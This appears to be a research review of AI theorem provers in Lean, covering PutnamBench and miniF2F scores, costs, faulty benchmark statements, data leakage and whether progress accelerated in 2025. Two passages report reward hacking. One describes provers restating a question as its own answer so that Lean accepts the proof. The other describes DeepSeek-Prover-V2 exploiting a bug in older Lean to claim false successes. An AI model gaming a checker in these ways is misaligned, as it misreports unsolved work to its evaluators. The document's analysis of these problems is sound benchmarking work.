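In August 2026, Logical Intelligence reported that its prover, Aleph, had solved all 672 Lean problems in PutnamBench. The company says it sent the final results to the benchmark's maintainers for verification on 25 August and that the results appeared on the leaderboard the same day.

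Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* (2026) gives these averages per solved problem, with the extremes:

| | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 h 9 min | 2.5 min | 69 h 29 min |
| Cost | $73.98 | $0.09 | $1,468.74 |
| Calls to Lean | 2,538 | 4 | 37,061 |
| Lines of Lean | 924 | 7 | 7,598 |
| Lemmas and theorems | 18 | 1 | 100 |

The average cost hides a steep rise towards the end. Aleph attempted the problems in several runs, each with a higher spending limit for those still unsolved. The figures in Logical Intelligence's report of December 2025 and its report of January 2026 make it possible to break down the cost:

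| Run | Limit per problem | Newly solved | Average cost of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 500 | $23 |
| 2 | $300 | 137 | $168 |
| 3 | $1,000 | 31 | $349 |
| 4 | an additional $500 | 4 | about $1,080 |

The first 500 problems make up three-quarters of the benchmark but account for less than a quarter of the $49,714 total cost. The costs include failed attempts, except those made before Aleph corrected the statements of 28 problems.

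Better models, as well as more spending, may account for part of the gain after the first run. Logical Intelligence says it favoured more expensive models in the second run, and seven months passed between the third set of results and the last. Still, $74 is a modest price for a formal proof of a Putnam problem, given that the proofs average over 900 lines.

### General-purpose models with Lean tools

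Aleph is fine-tuned for proving that code is correct, but a much simpler set-up can also work well. In December 2025, *The Three Horsemen* (Patel, 2025) tested ready-made coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, at G-Research, a quantitative finance company. Patel prompted each agent to replace the `sorry` in a file with a valid proof, compile the file, and leave the theorem and its definitions unchanged.

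The best configuration proved 213 PutnamBench problems, about a third of the benchmark, and all the configurations together proved 220. The leading open prover had proved 86 a few months earlier. Lean-specific tools, written instructions and AI-generated informal proofs made very little difference, according to Patel's preliminary notes. One reason may be that Claude barely used the additional Lean tools.

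*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a simple loop. A language model receives a Lean file and proposes a proof of the chosen theorem. If the attempt fails, the next prompt contains the model's earlier reasoning, its code, and feedback from Lean or a reviewing agent.

MerLean-Prover adds more structure but no training. Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 in three separate roles. A planning agent maintains a list of lemmas ordered by dependency, and a Lean agent works on one lemma at a time. Checking agents judge whether a lemma is true, whether it needs splitting, and whether the Lean version still proves the statement in the plan.

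One of their examples is Burnside's theorem on permutation groups of prime degree. The first plan had six statements. The Lean agent produced a version of one lemma that compiled, but a checker rejected it because it was weaker than the planned lemma. Later, a checker found that another lemma was false because it lacked an assumption. After repeated splitting, the plan had 32 statements, and the Lean agent proved them all.

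The theorem comes from FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. MerLean-Prover proved ten, although one took longer than the four-hour limit. OpenGauss, the best earlier open system, proved eight, and Claude Code alone proved four. Within the time limit, MerLean-Prover led OpenGauss by only one theorem. It also cost $213 on the four theorems with published costs for both systems, compared with $56 for OpenGauss.

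Model size still mattered. Li and colleagues ran the same system with two smaller Claude models on four of the theorems. Sonnet 4.6 proved all four, more slowly but usually at lower cost. Haiku 4.5 proved only the two easier ones, and on one of these it cost almost twice as much as Opus because it needed nine lemmas instead of three.

Replanning can also go wrong with the strongest model. MerLean-Prover normally proved the Banach–Stone theorem in about four hours, but in one run the plan grew to 58 statements and the proof took 17 hours. Li and colleagues suspect the system chose an approach for which mathlib had few useful lemmas.

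### Whether specialised training still pays

In late 2025, specialised training still gave an advantage. The prover in Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 359 PutnamBench problems without a planner, while Patel's coding agents solved 213, though their budgets differed. Early in 2026, Numina-Lean-Agent, without special training, matched AxiomProver's 12 out of 12 on the Putnam, and MerLean-Prover later did the same in far less time. Both had the advantage of attempting the problems after the contest, when solutions were public. But DeepMind's experiments on Erdős problems also suggest that general-purpose models can succeed without a specialised prover, since Gemini with Lean solved all nine without AlphaProof.

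Specialised systems still appear at the top of the rankings. In September 2026, AxiomProver led lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a public ranking on hard formalisation problems, after solving 264 of them. Liu lists AxiomProver as a system that relies on specialised fine-tuning. But it also combines several agents, so its lead may come as much from how they are organised as from training.

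A specialised prover no longer seems necessary for the highest contest scores, but it could still make those scores cheaper to reach. In Hilbert, for example, a small prover handles many lemmas before the system has to call Gemini. Hilbert solved only two fewer miniF2F problems with a 7-billion-parameter prover than with a 32-billion-parameter one, so the prover does not need to be large. A direct test would run one planner twice on the same budget, once with a small trained prover for the lemmas and once with a general-purpose model for everything.

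## What the scores leave out: attempts, cost, faulty statements and leaked problems

Developers rarely test their provers with the same amount of computation, so a difference between two scores may reflect computation as much as ability. Scores can also mislead if a benchmark's statements are faulty or contain the answer, or if the model saw solutions in training.

### Attempts and computation

Ren and colleagues tested the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with several limits on the number of attempts, and its score rose as the limit increased. The token counts below assume that every attempt used 6,752 tokens, the average length.

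| Attempts per problem | Tokens per problem | miniF2F test | Gain per doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,752 | 61.9% | – |
| 32 | 216,000 | 82.4% | 4.1 points |
| 1,024 | 6.9 million | 86.6% | 0.8 points |
| 8,192 | 55 million | 88.9% | 0.8 points |

The curve flattens because the problems differ in difficulty. The first few attempts prove the problems that the model can usually do, and later attempts add only those it rarely does. If a model proves a theorem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p were 0.619 for every problem, eight attempts would prove practically all of them. For a theorem with p = 0.001, the chance of success is 3% in 32 attempts, 64% in 1,024 and over 99.9% in 8,192.

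GPT-f scored 29.2% in 2021 with 8 attempts per problem, and DeepSeek later scored 88.9% with 8,192. Giving DeepSeek more than one attempt accounts for 27 of the 60 points between them. Comparing both models at 8 attempts would still not be fair, because one GPT-f attempt was a whole search.

Comparing scores at equal computation would be fairer. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter the model uses. The Lean version of GPT-f had 837 million parameters and could try 16,384 tactics per problem, which comes to about 5.5 × 10^14 operations at an assumed 20 tokens per tactic. DeepSeek's model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so a single attempt takes about 5.0 × 10^14 operations. With these nearly equal budgets, GPT-f scored 29.2% and DeepSeek's model scored 61.9%.

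By this estimate, a little over half of the 60 points remain at equal computation. The estimate leaves out training, which took far more computation for the newer model, and the time spent reading prompts and running Lean. If it is wrong by a factor of three, the comparison might shift by about ten points. Developers could make such estimates unnecessary by publishing scores at every level of computation, including the checker's processor time.

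The number of attempts is an even poorer measure of the budget when the prover is an agent. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) ran four recent general-purpose models once on each PutnamBench problem. In an ordinary coding agent, Claude Opus 5 proved 667 of the 672 problems and Claude Opus 4.8 proved 587. Each run counts as one attempt, but the agent can test and repair its proof many times during the run.

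The reasoning-effort setting is also a hidden compute budget. On the six problems of the 2026 Olympiad, GPT-5.6 Sol proved zero to two at low effort, three or four at medium effort, and all six in every run only at extra-high effort. Maestro uses one coordinating model to direct several others and can revise the whole plan. With the same model, it proved three to five problems at low effort and all six in every run at high effort and above. A reported "pass@1" for GPT-5.6 Sol on this contest could range from 0% to 100%, depending on the setting.

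### Faulty statements

Ospanov and colleagues checked all 488 miniF2F problems by hand and found errors in about 40% of the formal statements. Sixteen statements were unprovable, 13 of them in the test half, so no prover could score above 231 out of 244 (94.7%) on the original test half. Seed-Prover's score of 243 is possible only on a version in which most of those 13 statements had already been repaired.

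One of the false statements is that if r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3, then r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. It would be true if the exponent 1/3 meant the cube root taught in school. But Lean defines powers of negative numbers by a more general rule, under which (−8)^(1/3) is 1 instead of −2. A value of r near −143.6 therefore also satisfies the assumption, and r³ + 1/r³ is then about −3 million.

Other faults make a problem trivial. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N. An early version expressed "minimal" by assuming that no natural number below N is a period. Those numbers include 0, and every word has period 0, since shifting it by no places leaves it unchanged. The assumption is therefore contradictory,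 and a prover can derive the conclusion from it without doing any combinatorics. CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement.

The most common fault in miniF2F was milder, a formal statement that was true but easier than the contest problem. For example, one problem asks for the distance between the two points where the curve y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original Lean version represented the points by coordinates a, b, c and d and supplied the equations they satisfy, so the prover only had to do algebra. The corrected version defines the curve and the line as sets of points in the plane, so the prover also has to derive those equations.

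Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 Lean statements and published two new versions of the benchmark. In the first, the formal and English statements match and both include the answer. The second restores the wording of the original contests where it can, so the prover often has to find the answer too. They then gave five provers 32 attempts at each test problem in all three versions:

| Prover | Original | Corrected, answer supplied | Corrected, contest wording |
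|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover, 7 billion parameters | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, smaller version | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Correcting the statements lowered every score by five to ten points, even though it made 13 previously unprovable problems provable. The older provers had depended more on the simplifications. On the 45 test problems that the original version had simplified most, the first Goedel-Prover solved 33 before the corrections and 13 after, while Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 42 before and 36 after.

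Corrections can also raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with proven faults from four benchmarks and repaired them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's small model and Kimina-Prover had solved none of the faulty versions. After the repairs, the DeepSeek model solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two.

Faulty statements are common in other benchmarks too. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports mistakes in the Lean 4 versions of 118 of the 371 ProofNet problems (31.8%). Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks and found 398 faults, each with a machine-checkable certificate. Half were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, and the total counts some problems more than once because they appear in several versions. The team also found at least five versions of miniF2F in wide use, and many papers don't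 say which one they tested on.

PutnamBench had fewer known errors. During its run on the benchmark, Aleph compared the formal statements with the English ones and proposed corrections to 28 of the 672, or 4.2%. Logical Intelligence checked each correction by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28. The maintainers' acceptance matters because a prover could make its own test easier by editing it.

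Maestro instead found false statements by formally disproving them. On PutnamBench, it proved up to 669 statements and disproved two more. Since no sound prover can prove a false statement, Maestro's copy of the benchmark probably lacked at least two corrections that Aleph's had. Maestro also disproved six of the 100 problems in FATE-X, so at most 94 were provable, and its best score there was 91.

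### The whole task from English

A contestant reads a problem in ordinary language, but these benchmarks usually give a prover a formal statement. Ospanov and colleagues measured the difference this makes by having a model translate each problem into Lean first. The translator had up to 128 attempts to write a statement Lean could read, and the prover then had 32 attempts to prove it. Lean experts compared each proved theorem with the original contest problem and gave no credit if the translation had oversimplified the problem.

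The best combination on the test half was Kimina's translator with Goedel-Prover-V2:

| Version of miniF2F | Given the formal statement | From English, any proof counts | From English, only faithful proofs count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Corrected, answer supplied | 74.2% | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrected, contest wording | 72.5% | 65.6% | 61.5% |

When the task includes translation, the score drops from 82.0% to 49.2% on the original benchmark, but by only 4.5 points on the first corrected version. The original English statements were often incomplete or simplified, so even an accurate translation could fail to match the contest problem. With the contest wording, the drop is 11 points, which is probably the best estimate of how much harder the task is with translation included. The best result on the original benchmark is about 36% according to the abstract,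 close to the 35.2% of an earlier prover, Kimina-Prover.

Automated judges would have missed much of the problem. On the original test half, a language model approved 97.5% of the statements from another translator, Herald, while the human experts approved only 62.7%.

### Supplied answers

Problem 5 of the 1997 Olympiad is to find all pairs of positive integers with x^(y²) = y^x. MiniF2F's original statement includes the three solutions, (1, 1), (16, 2) and (27, 3), and the prover has to show that there are no others. The contest version leaves the set of solutions blank for the prover to fill in.

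Ospanov and colleagues scored the same provers on their two corrected versions, one for each setting. The contest wording lowered scores by only 1.7 to 3.7 points. This probably understates the effect of having to find the answer, because many problems in the set never asked for one, and the multiple-choice problems still list the options. On the Olympiad problems, the two strongest provers solved about half as many in the contest version as in the original, although some of that drop comes from other corrections.

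Letting a prover choose its own answer creates a new loophole, because it can restate the question as its answer. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prover that is asked to find all real x with x² = 4 and answers "the set of all x with x² = 4". Lean accepts the proof because the statement is true, but the prover hasn't solved the equation. Models can learn to use this shortcut for easy rewards during reinforcement learning. The remedy is to compare the answer with a known one or to restrict what counts as an answer. Lin's team lets its prover propose new answers only when all the existing candidates are whole numbers or decimals.

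They also use answers to detect bad translations. If a problem has exactly one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two, the formal statement must be wrong. One problem asks how many children can share 12 sweets if each gets 4. The translation left out the 4 and required only a number that divides 12, so both 3 and 6 were provable. The test flagged at least 6.1% of the statements from three open translation models, but only 1.8% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. It misses any wrong statement that still allows only one answer, so the true error rates are higher.

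Language models can often find a problem's answer themselves, as Gemini did for AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad, so supplying it probably inflates scores less than faulty statements do, at least on miniF2F.

### Leaked solutions and familiar wording

Almost every problem in miniF2F and PutnamBench has a solution in English on the web, and some have public Lean proofs. A model's training data may include these, so the model could reuse the main idea to write a correct proof, and Lean would accept it.

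Some results suggest that models do better on text from their training data. When Ospanov and colleagues corrected miniF2F's English statements, the single-attempt accuracy of two specialised translators fell on the test half, from 55.3% to 51.6% for Herald and from 88.1% to 79.5% for Kimina's translator. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model, improved from 46.3% to 51.6%. Because the corrected statements were clearer, the team suspects that the specialised models had been trained on the originals. The corrected problems were also somewhat harder, which could explain part of the decline.

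Small changes in how a problem is formalized can also affect whether provers solve it. One AMC problem contains logarithms to base 2, 20 and 40. The original Lean version used a quotient for each, such as log 80 / log 2, and the corrected version uses Lean's function for logarithms to a given base. The two forms are equal by definition, yet three of the provers, including Kimina-Prover, failed on the corrected version.

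*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Lixing Li, 2026) tested how much models depend on familiar names. Li used the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial whose 68 theorems build up arithmetic from a few axioms. A program replaced characters in the names of all definitions, axioms and theorems, at five levels from light misspelling to random strings. The logic stayed the same, but a name such as `add` no longer revealed that an operation was addition. The models could not use mathlib or powerful tactics, and Li queried each model five times per theorem at every level.

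| Model | p-value for a change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5 | 0.086 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.308 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the names had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, accuracy fell significantly for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not for the three reasoning models. All five models took longer to answer.

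This is useful evidence that reasoning models do more than match familiar names. But a p-value above 0.05 doesn't rule out an effect, and GPT-5's was fairly close to that threshold. As Li points out, a model might also recognise ordinary arithmetic from its structure, although none of the models mentioned doing so. The theorems are much easier than contest problems, so the study can't show whether a model has memorised the solution to a particular Putnam problem.

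New problems are a better test of leakage. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both date from before the July 2026 Olympiad, and the Maestro team switched off web access. The results, out of six problems in a single run, were as follows:

| Model | Coding agent | With Maestro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 |

Difficulty organising long proofs, rather than leakage, probably explains why Opus 4.8 proved only one of six new Olympiad problems with an agent that had proved 87% of PutnamBench. The model proved five with Maestro, which had no access to the solutions either. Six problems are too few to measure a small effect of leakage, but models that relied mainly on memorised solutions could not have produced these results. AxiomProver's eight proofs by the end of the 2025 Putnam contest are further evidence against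 such reliance.

The same coding agents scored much lower on theorems from recent research papers, proving between 11 and 25 of the 48 in the June 2026 release of arXivLean. These theorems are harder as well as newer, so the difference from PutnamBench cannot be used to measure leakage.

### Proofs that exploit the checking software

Reinforcement learning rewards anything that the checking software accepts, including false successes. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced at least three of these, including one on a miniF2F problem and two on PutnamBench problems. A fault in older versions of Lean, which its developers have since fixed, made the software report no error even though the theorem had never reached the kernel.

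Lean's checker, comparator, guards against many such faults by independently rechecking the finished proof. It also rejects proofs that rely on Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel and has known bugs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution that comparator does not solve every problem of this kind.

The known effect on scores is tiny. One miniF2F problem is worth 0.4 percentage points, and two PutnamBench problems are worth 0.3. Other cases may have gone undetected.

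### How much of the rise survives

Ospanov and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison between DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, from 2024, and Goedel-Prover-V2, from 2025, with 32 attempts each. The score rose by 32.0 points on the original miniF2F, by 33.2 points on the corrected statements with the answer supplied, and by 34.4 points with the contest wording. Faulty statements and supplied answers inflated both scores by about ten points, so they don't account for the rise. If the provers start from English and only faithful proofs count, the rise is smaller, at 23.4 points (from 38.1% to 61.5%).

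Equal attempts don't mean equal computation, because DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes a long passage of reasoning before each proof. At equal computation, its estimated lead over GPT-f is about 33 points instead of 60, before any correction for leaked problems or faulty statements. No team has rerun GPT-f on the corrected benchmark, so the rise since 2021 is less certain. Correcting the faulty statements would probably lower both scores, as it did for the five provers above.

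Leakage is the hardest threat to measure. It may well have added some points to scores on old contest problems, especially as more Lean proofs became public. But the 2026 Olympiad results show that current systems can prove new problems at the highest contest level, which no language-model prover could do in 2021. Roughly half of the headline rise up to 2025 seems to come from better models using the same amount of computation per problem, and most of the rest from using more computation on each problem. Differences of a few points near the top of miniF2F are much less reliable, because they may come from different computation budgets or benchmark versions.

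## Whether the curve bent, and when

The best score on miniF2F rose from 29.2% in 2021 to 99.6% in 2025. Steady progress would also have raised the score a long way, so the rise alone doesn't show that progress sped up. The curve bent only if provers started to improve faster at some date and several teams' provers kept up the faster rate.

Other changes can look like a bend on a chart. A new idea can raise scores once, before progress returns to its old rate. Researchers can switch benchmarks, as they did when they shifted their attention from TPTP to miniF2F. Developers can also spend more on each problem, as Logical Intelligence did in Aleph's later PutnamBench runs.

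### Measuring progress in log-odds

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing slopes. Going from 50% to 51% on miniF2F means proving two or three more of the 122 unsolved problems, while going from 98% to 99% means proving half of the few that are left. Statisticians usually use log-odds instead, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share solved. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, has log-odds of ln 4 = 1.39. Each doubling of the odds adds 0.69, whether the score goes from 50% to 67% or from 98% to 99%.

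Log-odds also distinguish a bend from an ordinary S-curve. A score that follows the standard S-curve, the logistic curve, rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but its log-odds rise in a straight line.

In the forum thread where Tsoukalas and colleagues announced PutnamBench, Jason Rute said that his provers' scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed. Will Sawin replied that this can't continue forever, since the score would pass 100%. Geoffrey Irving suggested replacing the score with its log-odds, which he called the inverse sigmoid.

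The log-odds scale is unreliable at the extremes, and a perfect score has no finite value on it. Seed-Prover solved 243 of 244 problems, which gives log-odds of 5.49, and solving one fewer would have given 4.80.

### miniF2F scores by date

The leaderboard *Automated Theorem Proving on miniF2F-test* gives dates for many earlier results, but it mixes Lean with Isabelle and omits the number of attempts. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives dates and numbers of attempts for several later results. Each row below is a new record, except the last, which is the best score by an open model with 32 attempts.

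| Date | Prover | Budget per problem | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2021 | Lean GPT-f | 8 searches | 29.2% | −0.89 |
| Feb 2022 | Polu and colleagues | 64 searches | 36.6% | −0.55 |
| May 2022 | Evariste | 64 searches | 41.0% | −0.36 |
| Sep 2023 | Lyra (Isabelle) | 200 attempts | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| Aug 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 204,800 texts | 63.5% | 0.55 |
| Oct 2024 | InternLM2.5-StepProver | 256 searches | 65.9% | 0.66 |
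| Dec 2024 | HunyuanProver | 600 searches | 68.4% | 0.77 |
| Feb 2025 | BFS-Prover | over 2,048 searches | 72.95% | 0.99 |
| Apr 2025 | Kimina-Prover Preview | 8,192 attempts | 80.7% | 1.43 |
| Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 8,192 attempts | 88.9% | 2.08 |
| Jul 2025 | Seed-Prover | many rounds of revision | 99.6% | 5.49 |
| Aug 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2, with correction | 32 attempts | 90.4% | 2.24 |

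Log-odds rose by 1.44 from August 2021 to August 2024, or about 0.48 a year. They rose by another 1.69 in the following year if the end point is Goedel-Prover-V2's 90.4%. Seed-Prover had already scored 99.6%, but a slope based on that score would depend heavily on one or two problems, so the lower score is the more cautious choice. The slope therefore rose from about 0.5 to at least 1.7 a year, even though Goedel-Prover-V2 made 32 attempts while the August 2024 prover generated 204,800 texts.

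The faster progress began after August 2024. HunyuanProver's score in December was still in line with a rise of 0.5 a year since 2021. A comparison at 32 attempts per problem narrows the date further. Wizwand's *Automated Theorem Proving on miniF2F Easy Mode (test)* lists the number of problems solved, shown here with the provers' release dates:

| Released | Prover | Solved, out of 244 | Log-odds |
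|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 122 | 0.00 |
| Feb 2025 | Goedel-Prover | 141 | 0.31 |
| Apr 2025 | Kimina-Prover Preview | 168 | 0.79 |
| Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 201 | 1.54 |
| Aug 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 215 | 2.00 |

Log-odds rose by 0.31 in the six months to February 2025 and by 1.69 in the next six, so if the curve bent, it bent in spring 2025.

MiniF2F can't show whether the faster rate lasted, because almost no problems are left to solve. Wizwand still listed 99.6% as the top score in June 2026. The test also barely separates open models any more. Leang and colleagues compared their two provers with the two Goedel-Prover-V2 models and found that all four solved the same 203 of the 244 problems, while none solved 22 others. The models differed only on the remaining 19.

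### PutnamBench scores by date

| Date | Prover | Budget per problem | Solved | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2024 | GPT-4o | 10 attempts | 1 of 640 | −6.46 |
| Mar 2025 | Self-Play Theorem Prover | 4,096 attempts | 8 of 657 | −4.40 |
| Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1,024 attempts | 49 of 658 | −2.52 |
| Jul 2025 | Seed-Prover | 18 days on an H20 chip | 331 of 657 | 0.02 |
| Aug 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 (best open model) | 184 attempts with correction | 86 of 644 | −1.87 |
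| Sep 2025 | Hilbert | varies | 462 of 660 | 0.85 |
| Late 2025 | Aleph, first run | $100 limit | 500 of 660 | 1.14 |
| Dec 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 days on an H20 chip | 580 of 660 | 1.98 |
| Dec 2025 | Aleph, second run | $300 limit | 637 of 672 | 2.90 |
| Jan 2026 | Aleph, third run | $1,000 limit | 668 of 672 | 5.12 |
| Aug 2026 | Aleph, final run | $500 more | 672 of 672 | – |

Self-Play Theorem Prover, an open model that invents its own practice theorems, held the PutnamBench record in March 2025 with eight problems solved. Six months later the record was 462. The gain is about 5.2 in log-odds, but PutnamBench has no scores from before 2024 to compare it with.

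Spending also rose. In March 2025 Tsoukalas and colleagues gave four general-purpose models one attempt at each problem, and none solved any. Running OpenAI's o3-mini on all 657 problems cost about $20, or three cents each. Aleph spent an average of $74 per solved problem, more than 2,000 times as much. It solved its last 35 problems largely because of a higher spending limit and corrected problem statements, so they are weak evidence about the curve's slope.

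The two versions of Seed-Prover allow a much fairer comparison. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench* lists both with their computing budgets. In five months the score rose from 50.4% to 87.9%, a gain of about 2.0 in log-odds, while the computing time per problem on the same type of chip fell from 18 days to 10.

### Comparison with symbolic provers

| Problems and provers | First score | Last score | Log-odds per year |
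|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP, all provers | 78.0% (Nov 2015) | 79.9% (Jun 2023) | 0.015 |
| Mizar library, symbolic provers with learned guidance | 40.6% (2013) | about 60% (2023) | 0.08 |
| miniF2F, Lean tools without a model | 18.0% (2021) | 50.0% (Oct 2026) | 0.3 |
| miniF2F, language models | 29.2% (Aug 2021) | 63.5% (Aug 2024) | 0.48 |
| miniF2F, language models | 63.5% (Aug 2024) | 90.4% (Aug 2025) | 1.7 |

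These slopes are only roughly comparable across sets of problems, because the same improvement can raise one score a lot and another hardly at all. Suppose a new version of a prover doubles the odds of success on every problem. If the old version had a 50% chance on each problem, the score rises to 67% and its log-odds rise by 0.69. If the old version had a 99.9% chance on half the problems and a 0.1% chance on the rest, the score stays at about 50% and its log-odds rise by 0.003.

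TPTP is closer to the second case because symbolic provers gain little from extra time on it. Its slope of 0.015 therefore probably understates how much the provers improved, and the ratio of more than 100 to 1 between the last row and the first shouldn't be taken literally.

The miniF2F rows use the same set of problems, apart from corrections. Before August 2024, the gap between language models (0.48 a year) and tools without one (about 0.3 a year) is surprisingly small. The second figure relies on Xu's single result for ViaLean and includes improvements to Lean itself. Symbolic tools show no sign of the 2025 acceleration, but there are too few scores to rule one out.

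### An ordinary S-curve

If nothing changed in 2025 and miniF2F was in the steep middle of its S-curve, the log-odds should have kept rising at 0.5 a year. The record would then have been about 74% in August 2025 and would have reached 90.4% around the end of 2027.

An S-curve need not be logistic, though. If many of miniF2F's problems were about equally difficult, steadily improving provers would have become able to solve them at about the same time, and even the log-odds would have risen faster for a while.

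In early 2025 the best provers had solved about 70% of miniF2F but only 1% of PutnamBench, and both scores then rose sharply within the same few months. Two benchmarks at such different stages are unlikely to have reached the steepest parts of their curves together by chance, so a change in the provers is a more plausible cause of both rises.

### Steady growth in computation

Developers have used more computation every year, which might explain the whole curve without a break in the trend. If so, a newer prover should do no better than an older one given the same amount of computation.

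The table below compares three provers at roughly equal computation per problem, again counting two operations per parameter for each token. The computation figures are based on assumed lengths of 20 tokens per tactic for the 2022 prover and 762 tokens per proof for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The second length is the average for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's successor when run without reasoning. The score for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 is an estimate based on its results at 128 and 3,200 attempts.

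| Date | Prover | Budget per problem | Operations | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 | Polu and colleagues | 262,144 tactics | 0.8 × 10^16 | 36.6% | −0.55 |
| Aug 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | about 1,500 proofs | 1.6 × 10^16 | about 54% | 0.16 |
| Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 32 proofs with reasoning | 1.6 × 10^16 | 82.4% | 1.54 |

The slope is about 0.3 a year between the first two data points and about 2 a year between the last two. The assumptions about length have little effect, because doubling the number of proofs adds less than one point to V1.5's score at this level. More computation per problem therefore can't explain the acceleration.

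With a much smaller budget of about 5 × 10^14 operations, enough for only one proof with reasoning, the slope rises only from about 0.3 to 0.6. The newer model's advantage is much larger when it can make several long attempts.

Training is harder to rule out as an explanation. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 started from a far larger pre-trained model than V1.5 did. Kripner and Straka estimate that pre-training the base model of an open prover such as BFS-Prover costs about a thousand times as much as their entire NanoProof project. Model size alone can't explain the gain, because the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 75.6% with 32 attempts, while V1.5, at the same size, scored 50.0%. But the smaller version of V2 benefited from data that larger models had helped to produce.

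For NanoProof, Kripner and Straka trained a small model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, about 258,000 proof steps from mathlib, and its own proofs of nearly 97,000 machine-translated problems. The model beat Evariste's 41.0% by almost ten points with about a ninetieth of the total computation, including training. If that improvement was spread evenly over the roughly four years between the two systems, the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months.

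Some of this saving came from Lean 4, a larger mathlib and practice problems that other teams had already translated. Kripner and Straka acknowledge that the compute figures are partly estimates. Still, the comparison is further evidence that methods and data improved as budgets grew. It covers only two systems, so it can't show whether the improvement accelerated.

### The arrival of language models

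The evidence looks more like a jump in scores when language models arrived than an immediate shift to faster progress in 2021 or 2022. In 2020 GPT-f raised the best score on held-out Metamath theorems from 21.2% to 56.2%, a gain of 1.56 in log-odds. Part of that gain came from repeated attempts. On miniF2F, the first language-model score was 0.63 higher in log-odds than that of the simple Lean search published with it.

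The miniF2F record then rose slowly, from 41.0% in May 2022 to 51.2% in September 2023. That is about 0.3 a year in log-odds, roughly the long-run rate for tools without a language model. In those years, language models gave provers a higher starting score but did not yet make them improve faster.

### Long reasoning and agents

The remaining candidate is the combination of reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which should have raised scores around the time the first provers to use it appeared. The timing fits, since Kimina-Prover Preview and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 both came out in April 2025 and scores at 32 attempts rose most between February and April.

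Reinforcement learning alone does not explain the change well, because DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 had already used it in 2024 and gained only one to three points. General reasoning skill was not enough either. The four models that solved nothing on PutnamBench in March 2025 included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason at length. Their proofs often looked right but failed because of syntax errors, and some mixed Lean 3 with Lean 4. Reasoning models became useful provers once developers trained them on Lean or let them respond to its error messages.

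Long reasoning also accounts for only part of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's improvement over Goedel-Prover from two months earlier. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 73.8% in 32 attempts, or 1.04 in log-odds, compared with 0.31 for Goedel-Prover. Turning reasoning on added another 0.51, about two-fifths of the total gain. The rest came from other differences between the models, such as size and training data.

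Models that write a whole proof improved sharply and then slowed down. The best open model of this type solved 13.4% of PutnamBench in August 2025, and its successor solved 13.8% in June 2026.

Other systems took over. Those from ByteDance, Apple and others split theorems into lemmas, and general-purpose models quickly became better agents. In December 2025 the best of Patel's coding agents proved 213 PutnamBench problems. In the Maestro team's later tests with an ordinary coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 587 and Claude Opus 5 proved 667. The agents and spending differed, and more proofs were public by the time of the later tests, but the gain is too large to attribute to a small change in set-up.

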